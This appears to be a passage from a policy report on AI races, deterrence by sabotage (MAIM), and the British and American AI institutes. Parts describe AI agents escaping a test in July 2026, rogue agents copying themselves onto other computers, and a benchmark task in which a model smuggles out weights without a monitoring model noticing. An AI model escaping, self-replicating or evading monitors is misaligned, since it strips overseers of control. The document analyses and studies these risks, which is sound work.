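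Superintelligence projects have also become harder to distinguish from ordinary AI development since 2024. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI is increasingly helping companies build the next generation of AI. Work that leads to superintelligence could therefore look like routine product development from the outside.

### Why great powers fail to act on shared dangers

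In a 2023 dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so often fail to cooperate. The dissertation examined ten attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity, on subjects including nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, climate change and AI. In the major failures, concern about national survival prevailed. Leaders were warned that a technology endangered everyone and that a rival might gain from it, and they acted on the second warning.

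Atomic energy is the leading example of a race pushing safety aside. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. It would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. Each country feared the other's advantage more than the danger they shared, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

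Governments had more success with biological weapons, which they agreed to ban in a 1972 convention, though the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme. Brundage thinks the norm against these weapons has at least slowed their spread to smaller states and other groups. Governments also agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, despite the rivalry between the superpowers.

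Critics have used this history against Aschenbrenner's case for a national AI project. By one count, *Situational Awareness* mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times, and the threat it describes most vividly is China stealing a model, rather than the model itself. They conclude that he is promoting the kind of story that defeated cooperation in 1946. The critics describe his emphasis fairly, although he also wants the project for the sake of safety. They also doubt that officials who believe they are in a race for survival would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down.

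Sears's cases cannot settle whether national security framing caused appeals to humanity to fail. Nuclear weapons offered states enormous power, whereas the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had replacements and little military value. A technology's usefulness to states could explain both why leaders spoke about national survival and why they refused restraint. If so, AI is in the same position as atomic energy, and changing how leaders talk about it would not help much. The study is also somewhat circular, because Sears defined a failed appeal to humanity as one that did not produce an adequate response.

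Katzke and Futerman raise a different doubt in reply to Sears, who thought these failures counted against realism, the theory that states put survival first, since no state can survive the end of humanity. In their example, a government sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it builds superintelligence. If it refrains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers just as bad as the catastrophe. The government will build, although it believes in the danger and wants to survive. Race language need not have hidden the risk from anyone in this case. Each side sets aside its concern about control because it expects the other to go ahead.

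### How much danger a race makes acceptable

Race talk may also change how much risk people tolerate. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They contrast AI with the methods of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr had engineers estimate a risk and left it to society to decide how much risk to accept.

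For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, about the risk that people accept in ordinary life, and a design target of one per 100 million. In a country of 340 million people, the limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target three or four. The large gap left room for error.

When Khlaaf and West wrote in 2025, governments had agreed on no comparable figures for AI, and the two argue that AI companies filled the gap themselves. In their frameworks, some companies aim to show that a model will not undermine its safeguards or cause a catastrophe, but they do not say what chance of failure is acceptable. Khlaaf and West quote Vice President JD Vance's remark that the AI future will not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". They argue that fear of China makes such dismissals respectable, and that the armed forces end up with systems that would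 fail ordinary engineering standards.

If loss of control killed everyone, a government that accepted the 1.8 percent chance of it in a given year from the race illustration would expose each person to a risk of death 180 times Starr's upper limit.

However, the comparison is too favorable to nuclear practice, because Starr's limits were for power stations, not weapons. The Pentagon set numerical safety standards for bombs in 1968, then kept older bombs that did not meet them on alert for years. Officials set strict thresholds during the arms race, but the race weakened their will to enforce them.

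Khlaaf and West also partly disagree with people who worry about losing control of AI. They blame talk of existential risk, along with talk of a race, for pushing aside established safety engineering, and they regard claims about AI systems acting on their own as speculative. That view became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test in July 2026. Their point about thresholds holds either way, since people who fear loss of control should also want to know how much risk a government is prepared to accept.

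### Could a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, disputes the assumption that speed is the problem. In a chapter placed beside Brundage's, she argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do and assume the worst. Similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Kreps argues that faster and more visible progress would shorten the dangerous period, and that AGI might then help leaders avoid mistakes, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade.

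Kreps's argument depends on governments and companies being open enough to follow one another's progress through published tests and the use of computing power. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up could suffer if its rival stays secretive, and a race gives both of them more to hide. Openness may not help anyway. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Katzke and Futerman cite, teams that know more about their rivals' abilities can create more danger, because a team that sees a close contest has a stronger reason to skimp on precautions.

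Whether acceleration helps also depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of uncertainty that acceleration could shorten. Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On his timetable, further acceleration would remove little uncertainty and take away time that researchers need.

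The argument's main limit is that it concerns stability between states. Kreps considers false AI outputs that might mislead a government in a crisis, but not a system that resists correction. Two countries could understand each other perfectly and still both build AI they cannot control. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Kreps sounds closer to the displacement argument, saying that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

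Aschenbrenner makes the more common defence of racing, which is that a country in front can use part of its lead for safety work. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, however, a lead large enough for that would also make a rival consider theft or attack.

Leaders also have to know that they are ahead. In the late 1950s, American politicians campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead. Officials who make the same mistake about AI will not slow down, however large their lead.

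### The slowdowns of September 2026

In September 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies called for slower development while competition was intense, so their calls are a test of whether racing a rival pushes safety aside. Berkowitz (2026) reported the calls on 12 September in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was AI's growing role in building new AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the July incident at OpenAI. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. Neither reason was about China. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate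 with authoritarian ones.

Amodei treated competition with China as a limit on how far to slow. He wanted to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who also scaled back his company's development, mentioned American rather than Chinese competition. He wrote, according to ABC News, that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". President Trump played down the need to slow, telling reporters in Ireland the same month, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

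These statements count against the strongest version of the displacement argument, because Amodei called for delay even though he believed that AI was decisive and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using its most advanced new models for research on improving later ones. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

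The delay shows that a company can use some of its lead for caution. But Anthropic used part of the time to protect model weights from theft, which also helps in a race. Its lead was also over other American companies, so its decision is weaker evidence of what a government would do with a lead over China.

Concern about rivals still limited what Amodei was willing to propose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company itself would decide whether that condition had been met.

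Stefan Bauschard, an education writer, thinks Amodei's position contradicts itself. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why a country should expect to keep control of an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Amodei can answer that careful builders might control it and careless ones might not. That answer works only if the leading country takes more care, so it depends on the slowdown Amodei is asking for.

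His proposals may also undermine each other abroad. In the September essay, he asked Washington to seek coordination with Beijing and to stop selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports an angry Chinese response. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes an expert who called his rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". In a trust dilemma, each state's restraint depends on its confidence in the other. Export controls may protect the American lead, but they also give Beijing a reason to see a slowdown plan as an attempt to hold China back.

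On the four questions, the two companies did better than the president. Amodei named loss of control, put limits on his own company, gave outside evaluators access to its work, and accepted a delay that involved some sacrifice. All of this was voluntary, and another company could decline to do the same. Trump's remark points towards displacement, since he answered a call for caution by talking about winning. But the remark did not withdraw a safeguard, and the two governments opened talks on AI risks later that month.

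### Whether race language is the cause

The displacement argument is partly that people who hear AI described as a race become less willing to support safety measures. None of the works that support the argument tests this directly. Katzke and Futerman reason from a model, Sears compares historical cases, and Khlaaf and West analyse documents and engineering standards. Trump might have opposed a slowdown for the sake of economic growth even if China had no AI industry.

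A survey experiment could separate the effect of the language from the effect of the circumstances. Researchers would give officials or voters the same description of a powerful new model and tell a randomly chosen half that China was close behind. Both groups would then say whether they supported a three-month delay for testing, stronger protection against theft, and a power to order a shutdown. If the argument is right, mentioning China should reduce support for the delay and the shutdown power but not for the protection against theft. If support for all three fell equally, the cause might be a general dislike of regulation. If support for the delay held steady, the argument would be wrong about the effect of language. Katzke and Futerman's example would still hold in that case, because a government can fear losing control of AI, say so openly, and race anyway if it expects its rival to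 race.

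## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that fears falling behind in AI can race, hold back in the hope that its rival will too, or try to stop the rival. The most widely discussed plan for stopping a rival is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), which argues that the United States and China can keep each other from rushing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which each superpower could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own.

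Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepares training data and has worked for the Pentagon. Together they tried to write one policy for both people who fear losing control of AI and people who fear China.

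### The rival's dilemma

If an American project came close to building superintelligence, China's survival would be at risk whether or not the Americans kept control of the system. If they lost control, the system would threaten China along with everyone else. If they kept control, they might be able to develop weapons that disarm China, including its nuclear forces. China's leaders would therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeded, and American leaders would have the same reason to disable a Chinese project.

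In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. This distrust is also why Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, which rivals would detect and try to sabotage.

The danger to a rival comes from a gap in capability, so two countries that advance side by side have less to fear from each other's AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a gap to open suddenly if one country hands AI research over to AI, because a lead of a few months could then grow too large to close.

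### From espionage to missiles

States that want to stop a project have a range of options, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as an escalation ladder.

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the work, for example by tampering with training data so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling systems or power supply of a data centre.
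4. Armed forces destroy data centres physically.
5. The state threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attack as a last resort that will probably be unnecessary. The milder steps that come first give whoever is building the AI a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that some form of this standoff will arise by itself, since intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies and prepare cyberattacks. They do not expect it to be stable unless governments take further steps. They want governments to tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond, so that a small act of sabotage is not mistaken for the start of a war. They also want large data centres to be far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and inspections, partly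 by AI tools, that can distinguish a data centre being used to pursue superintelligence from one running an ordinary chatbot.

MAIM's most demanding condition is that each side leave its AI projects, including some of its most valuable computers, open to attack by its main adversary. Burying a data centre would take years and cost a great deal, and a rival could read the construction as preparation for a rush to dominance.

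### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence works on states that have something to lose, but terrorists have no data centres to threaten. The second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, therefore aims to keep dangerous AI away from them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced chips much as they track the material for nuclear bombs, using export licences and chips that can confirm their own location. Companies would guard their model weights, train models to refuse dangerous requests and check who is using the models for sensitive work.

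The remaining part, competitiveness, covers using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the supply. Hendrycks and colleagues also include legal duties for AI agents here, such as taking reasonable care and not deceiving people.

Nonproliferation and deterrence partly conflict, because nonproliferation calls for strong security around model weights, while deterrence requires that a rival state be able to get in. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a supporter of MAIM should want American companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China can see what they are doing and disrupt it without missiles. A company would then have to keep out criminals while remaining open to Chinese intelligence, and either group might learn of a weakness the other finds.

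### Three ways to lose control

The expert version of *Superintelligence Strategy* describes three routes to loss of control, and deterrence has a different role in each.

Control can erode gradually, a danger that Mowshowitz found missing from the Gladstone report. Competition pushes people to hand decisions to AI systems until they depend on the systems too heavily to take those decisions back. The remedies are mostly legal and political, such as duties for AI agents and rules that keep a human owner answerable for what an agent does.

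A person can also release a rogue agent deliberately. In 2023 a user instructed an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, but a more capable agent might steal money, copy itself onto other computers and become very hard to remove, so misuse would lead to loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on nonproliferation to prevent this, because people cannot release a powerful model without safeguards if they cannot get one.

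*Superintelligence Strategy* treats an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and build their own successors, as the most worrying route to losing control. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI that matches the best researchers and works 100 times as fast. Even if the copies sped up AI research only tenfold, they would compress a decade of development into a year. People would have little time to understand each new system before it had built the next.

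Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a government in a race would accept a 10 percent or higher risk of losing control of AI to avoid defeat. They contrast this with the limit Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. A 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times as high.

| Route | Main remedy | Role of deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual erosion | Legal duties for AI agents and accountable owners | Almost none, since the use is lawful and every country does it |
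| Rogue agents | Secure chips and weights, safeguards in models, checks on users | Little, since the culprit may not be a state |
| AI that improves AI | Research on control, and slower development under supervision | Central, since rivals threaten to stop a state that starts |

The allocation is sensible, but the remedy for the most dangerous route is the least certain to work. Researchers do not know how to keep control of a recursion, so the strategy relies on foreign governments to prevent one.

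### A threat that does not need misalignment

A simple illustration shows how little the threat depends on loss of control. Suppose that a rival's dominance would cost a state 80, and that sabotage costs 10 and succeeds half the time. If the state does nothing, it loses 80. If it attacks, it expects to lose

10 + 0.5 × 80 = 50.

Sabotage pays, although the chance of loss of control in this example is zero. Now let *p* be the chance that the rival loses control, at a cost of 100 to the state. Doing nothing costs 80(1 − *p*) + 100*p*, or 80 + 20*p*, and sabotage costs 10 plus half of that. The advantage of sabotage is therefore

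(80 + 20*p*) − (50 + 10*p*) = 30 + 10*p*.

Raising *p* from zero to 10 percent increases the advantage only from 30 to 31.

A general who thinks misalignment is science fiction has almost as much reason to threaten sabotage as a colleague who worries about it. This helps politically, because a government can adopt the policy without settling the scientific argument. But it may also push concern about losing control out of the discussion. Planners who can justify sabotage by the fear of domination don't need to find out whether anyone can control the system, and have no reason to pay for research on the question.

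The result changes if the builder is a trusted ally, because the state then has nothing to fear from the builder's dominance and its expected loss is only 100*p*. Sabotage is worthwhile if 0.5 × 100*p* is more than 10, so *p* must be above 20 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja say that allies would be gravely concerned about a recursion, but it is hard to imagine Britain attacking an American data centre over it. Deterrence therefore offers less protection against accidents in friendly countries than in rival ones, and none against accidents at home unless a foreign adversary steps in.

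### Red lines and detection

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would provoke an attack and the state making the threat can tell when that provocation has occurred. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that either condition holds. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI project moves towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

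Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, because a large fleet of AI systems doing research without people is a specific activity that spies could discover. They add that a red line need not be exact. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to bring down the power grid even though the generals have never defined "sufficiently".

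The grid example is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout but people might not notice when AI systems took over the last piece of research from them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering and that the early stages of a feedback loop have arguably begun. Companies have approached the line gradually, as the critics expected, and no government has declared that anyone crossed it.

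In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, David Abecassis objects that the line also comes too late. He argues that a state might go from automated research to a decisive weapon before its rival had understood the reports, and that a company trying to build a better AI programmer may produce a better AI researcher by accident. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If that proves wrong, they say, governments could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line.

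Abecassis would start with the earlier line, and suggests limits on making advanced chips or on the amount of computing power in one place. Foreign governments can observe both much more easily than a model's abilities. These limits would address loss of control more directly, because they would stop dangerous systems before anyone had to judge how dangerous they were. But they would also delay many useful applications of AI, which few governments would accept without stronger evidence of danger.

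Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways detection can fail. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project and set off a needless conflict. Or they might watch chips and data centres closely but miss a new algorithm that needs fewer of both. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, even though the United States had followed Chinese AI for years.

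Work spread across many laboratories and sites is even harder to monitor. Spying can also speed up the race it is meant to restrain, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that these problems arise in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their inspection proposals would reduce them. Spies would make mistakes without MAIM too, but a mistake matters more once both governments have prepared attacks and told each other to expect them.

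Inspections would help a great deal if states could get them. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but needs a believable threat to get inspections. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but that would amount to blackmail and give the rival good reason to distrust any resulting agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the leverage to build gradually, as states that dislike being watched and threatened come to prefer an agreement. Their account is plausible if governments have years to negotiate, but much less so in the last months before a recursion.

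### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

Sabotage that is worthwhile for the attacker may still fail to deter the builder. Suppose that dominance is worth 80 to the builder, that the project costs 10, and that the builder ignores the danger of losing control. If sabotage succeeds half the time, the builder expects

0.5 × 80 − 10 = 30,

and carries on. The attacks would have to succeed more than 87.5 percent of the time before the project stopped being worthwhile, because only then is the remaining chance of winning worth less than 10. Between 12.5 percent, where sabotage begins to pay for the attacker, and 87.5 percent, one side keeps building while the other keeps attacking.

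Abecassis has seen something similar in tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments. The American and Chinese sides routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace. Abecassis acknowledges that the exercises are a small sample. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can restore one from before an attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach.

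Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, had raised the same difficulty earlier in 2025. They argued that stopping a project voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as sabotage would, since it loses the programme either way, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. A builder that expects attacks must spend money and time on protection, which slows its research. If rivals concentrate their threats on recursion, the builder also has a reason to choose less risky methods. A state that fortifies its data centres and rejects every demand for inspection reveals its intentions. In the illustration, these burdens would have to raise the cost of the project from 10 to more than 40 before the builder gave up.

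The reply defends a more modest claim than the name "mutual assured AI malfunction" suggests, because it no longer holds that malfunction is assured. Delay could still be valuable to people who worry about losing control of AI, but only if researchers use the time for safety work. A developer that spends money on physical defences and counterintelligence may have less left for that work, and engineers working under attack are likely to cut corners. Covert tampering can also make a model less predictable, a danger the Harris brothers recognised in their own plan to delay Chinese projects.

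The two sides also disagree about whether an attack is feasible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think an attacker could succeed with much less, because frontier projects depend on a few very large sites, most companies have lax security, and a blockade of chip supplies could delay a project for months or years.

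On present evidence, AI projects do seem vulnerable to sabotage, but a successful threat would give builders a reason to harden them. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum see merit in deterrence because it slows both sides, but they warn that if projects became resistant to hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only threat left and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

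### Escalation

In the first illustration, sabotage left the attacker better off by 30. If sabotage might also start a war that would leave the attacker worse off by 1,000, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of war were below 3 percent. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders could not be confident that the chance was that low. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be far more provocative. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

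Nuclear deterrence avoids much of this difficulty because each side can wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formula. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π,

where *I* is the cost of launching the strike, *D* is the destruction that nuclear war would cause, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. Take *I* as 10 and *D* as 1,000. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, the value of winning has to be above about 122. If the enemy hides its missiles in submarines and the chance falls to 10 percent, the figure is 9,100. A secure arsenal therefore gives both governments a good reason not to shoot first.

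A state that loses the AI race may not get a second chance. If the winner controls its superintelligence, the winner may be too powerful to punish, and if the winner loses control, the other country suffers too. The threatened state therefore has to act before its rival wins. Mazarr concludes that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. He and his RAND colleagues expected governments to watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

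Hendrycks and Khoja say that the comparison with MAD is a teaching device and that critics take it too literally. They argue that MAIM depends on prevention, so it needs no surviving arsenal and no proof of who carried out an attack. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and hope it will hold for some years until governments can build something more stable. This answers the objection that MAIM lacks some features of MAD, but it does not make prevention safe. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States can destroy each other's cities.

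They also argue that an attack on a data centre is self-defence if the project inside is a bid for total power. Most governments today would regard such an attack as an act of war, because they see training an AI model as ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials come to understand the stakes, since MAD would also have seemed absurd in 1930. But if only one government changes its mind, the other will see the first attack as unprovoked aggression.

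### Dangers that no rival would attack over

The debate over MAIM is mostly about whether threats of sabotage can prevent dominance. Several kinds of loss of control would not provoke an attack even if the threats worked perfectly.

An accident may be too small to provoke sabotage, or too brief for sabotage to stop it. The July 2026 breakout at OpenAI gave no foreign government a reason to bomb the company's data centres, and a strike after the event would have accomplished nothing. Engineers can learn from such incidents how control fails, but a company that expected foreign powers to treat an escape as grounds for sabotage would have a strong incentive to hide it.

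States may also tolerate a danger they share. A commenter defending the paper beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article concedes that if the gap between the United States and China stays small, each has less incentive to attack. Both countries could then advance towards systems that neither can control. Fear of an accident could still lead one of them to act, but only if its leaders believed in misalignment, and the threat of sabotage was supposed to work without that belief.

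The same comment counts the theft of model weights as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Theft is a real remedy for a government that fears domination, but it makes matters worse for anyone who fears losing control of AI, since two governments then have a system that might escape. This is the clearest case in which the two fears that MAIM combines are reasons for opposite actions.

Deterrence cannot prevent humans from gradually losing control of AI. No state will threaten war because another lets AI run its banks, hospitals and ministries, especially if it is doing the same itself.

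### Who would want such a standoff?

Delaney separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the judgement that it should, and puts numbers on the prediction. He sees a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that China's attacks will set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Treating the estimates as largely independent gives

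0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

The result is an informed guess, but it helps show what must happen for deterrence to work. China has to understand the danger in time and accept great risks to prevent it, and American leaders then have to yield to an adversary's threats.

Whether the leading state should want this outcome depends heavily on the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose, in Delaney's scenarios, that an unrestricted American race has a 60 percent chance of producing a superintelligence that people can control, and that a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 80 percent. Suppose also that an American official values a future shared with China at 90 percent of one that the United States dominates. The slowdown is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the race. Even if the standoff could end in nuclear war, valued at zero, the official should still prefer it to the race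 as long as the chance of war is below one in six.

An official who is certain of keeping control of AI in both cases compares 0.9 with 1 and prefers the race, even with no risk of war. The weaker state can therefore threaten sabotage without believing that misalignment is a risk, but the leading state would welcome the result only if it believed this. Delaney adds that an American president might find it easier to back down by citing the country's own safety worries than by admitting that China had forced a retreat.

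No government is publicly known to have adopted MAIM. Abecassis asked in 2025 why, apart from export controls, states had made no threats and attempted no sabotage to stop AI progress. The question still has no public answer, but Mazarr suggests that neither side sees the contest in MAIM's terms. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition over applications as much as over the best model. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

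### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps. If so, no single step will give a country enough of an advantage to disarm another, or give its rivals reason to start a preventive war. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up its own research, watch the other closely, and protect its power grids, networks and data centres well enough to survive an attack.

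*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also written for RAND, takes a similar view. It argues that the United States should be able to absorb whatever happens on the way to AGI, and says explicitly that its strategy is not meant to win the race or restrict its pace.

These plans are less likely than MAIM to start a war, and they would handle some accidents better. Mazarr expects a series of separate dangers, including AI models that cause harm on their own. A country with secure networks and practised emergency services would cope with many of them. But hardening data centres removes the outside check that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to preserve. Alignment and control are the last item in Mazarr's long list of protective measures, and nothing in the plan would slow a dangerous project. If a superintelligence did escape,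 resilience might offer no protection.

Rendall and colleagues name loss of control as one of three dangers of a race, along with defeat and war, and conclude that any analysis that leaves it out is "drastically incomplete". They want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race. Their approach requires governments to care about control for its own sake. That makes it better suited to the danger than either sabotage or resilience, but it also makes it harder to persuade officials who do not already share the concern.

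### The four questions

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss loss of control, including the gradual kind that many security writers overlook. Their measures would also constrain the United States. If its government accepted MAIM, it would have to leave its data centres exposed to sabotage, open them to inspection and forgo a rush to superintelligence through fully automated research. But deterrence would not require every model to pass a test, or empower the government to shut down a system that misbehaves.

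The strategy calls for research on control, but the threat of sabotage requires money for spies, hackers and inspectors. No government has publicly committed funds to either as part of a MAIM policy.

In theory, concern about losing control of AI holds up better against pressure to move fast under this approach than under the Manhattan Project proposals, because the threat of attack makes the fastest route to superintelligence dangerous. The restraint lasts only as long as a rival can detect the project and attack it. A government that learned to hide or fortify its data centres could resume racing without having changed its views.

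The proposal absorbs concern about AI improving AI and leaves the rest to ordinary law and security. Officials who adopted only parts of it would probably keep the chip controls and sabotage plans, which also help them compete with China, and drop the measures that restrain their own side, such as inspections and data centres left vulnerable to sabotage. They would then be treating loss of control as a risk only in other countries' laboratories.

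## The British and American AI institutes after they were renamed

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test the most advanced systems. Both governments therefore already had offices that could look for dangerous behaviour in models built on their own side when Hendrycks and colleagues proposed deterrence by sabotage. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. By November 2026, the British institute was warning the prime minister that humans might lose control of AI, while CAISI's official remit did not mention loss of control.

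### The reasons the two governments gave

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks he had in mind: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would form a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

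Every risk on that list is a form of misuse. The government's list at the institute's launch in November 2023 had ranged from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI completely, and the new one seemed to leave out all of these. But Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. In a written statement ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The government had not dropped the subject of losing control, although the press release alone gave that impression.

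The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, gave a very different reason for the American change. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He still wanted the centre to check that commercial systems were secure. The change was therefore only partly securitization, because it moved the centre towards commerce and competition as much as towards security.

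Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the old American institute as focused on understanding AI's inherent risks and advising on how to reduce them. Lutnick told the new centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Evaluators can demonstrate that a model helps a novice with a dangerous synthesis, but they can't demonstrate a catastrophic loss of control in advance and can only test for some of the abilities that would make one possible. The wording gives officials an easy reason to put off such tests, though it does not forbid them. The remit includes looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in connection with adversaries' AI systems.

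### Testing for loss of control in Britain

According to techUK (2025), the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025, less than three months after changing its name. The agenda lists autonomous systems as one of six risk areas. The team working on that area studies whether models are able to defeat the measures meant to control them and, separately, whether they are inclined to try. Ability and inclination are two of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for severe loss of control.

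The team borrows methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a disaster and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The team also breaks down a dangerous ability, such as self-replication, into smaller ones and builds tests for each. In one of the 50 tasks in its self-replication benchmark, a model has to smuggle out model weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI model noticing.

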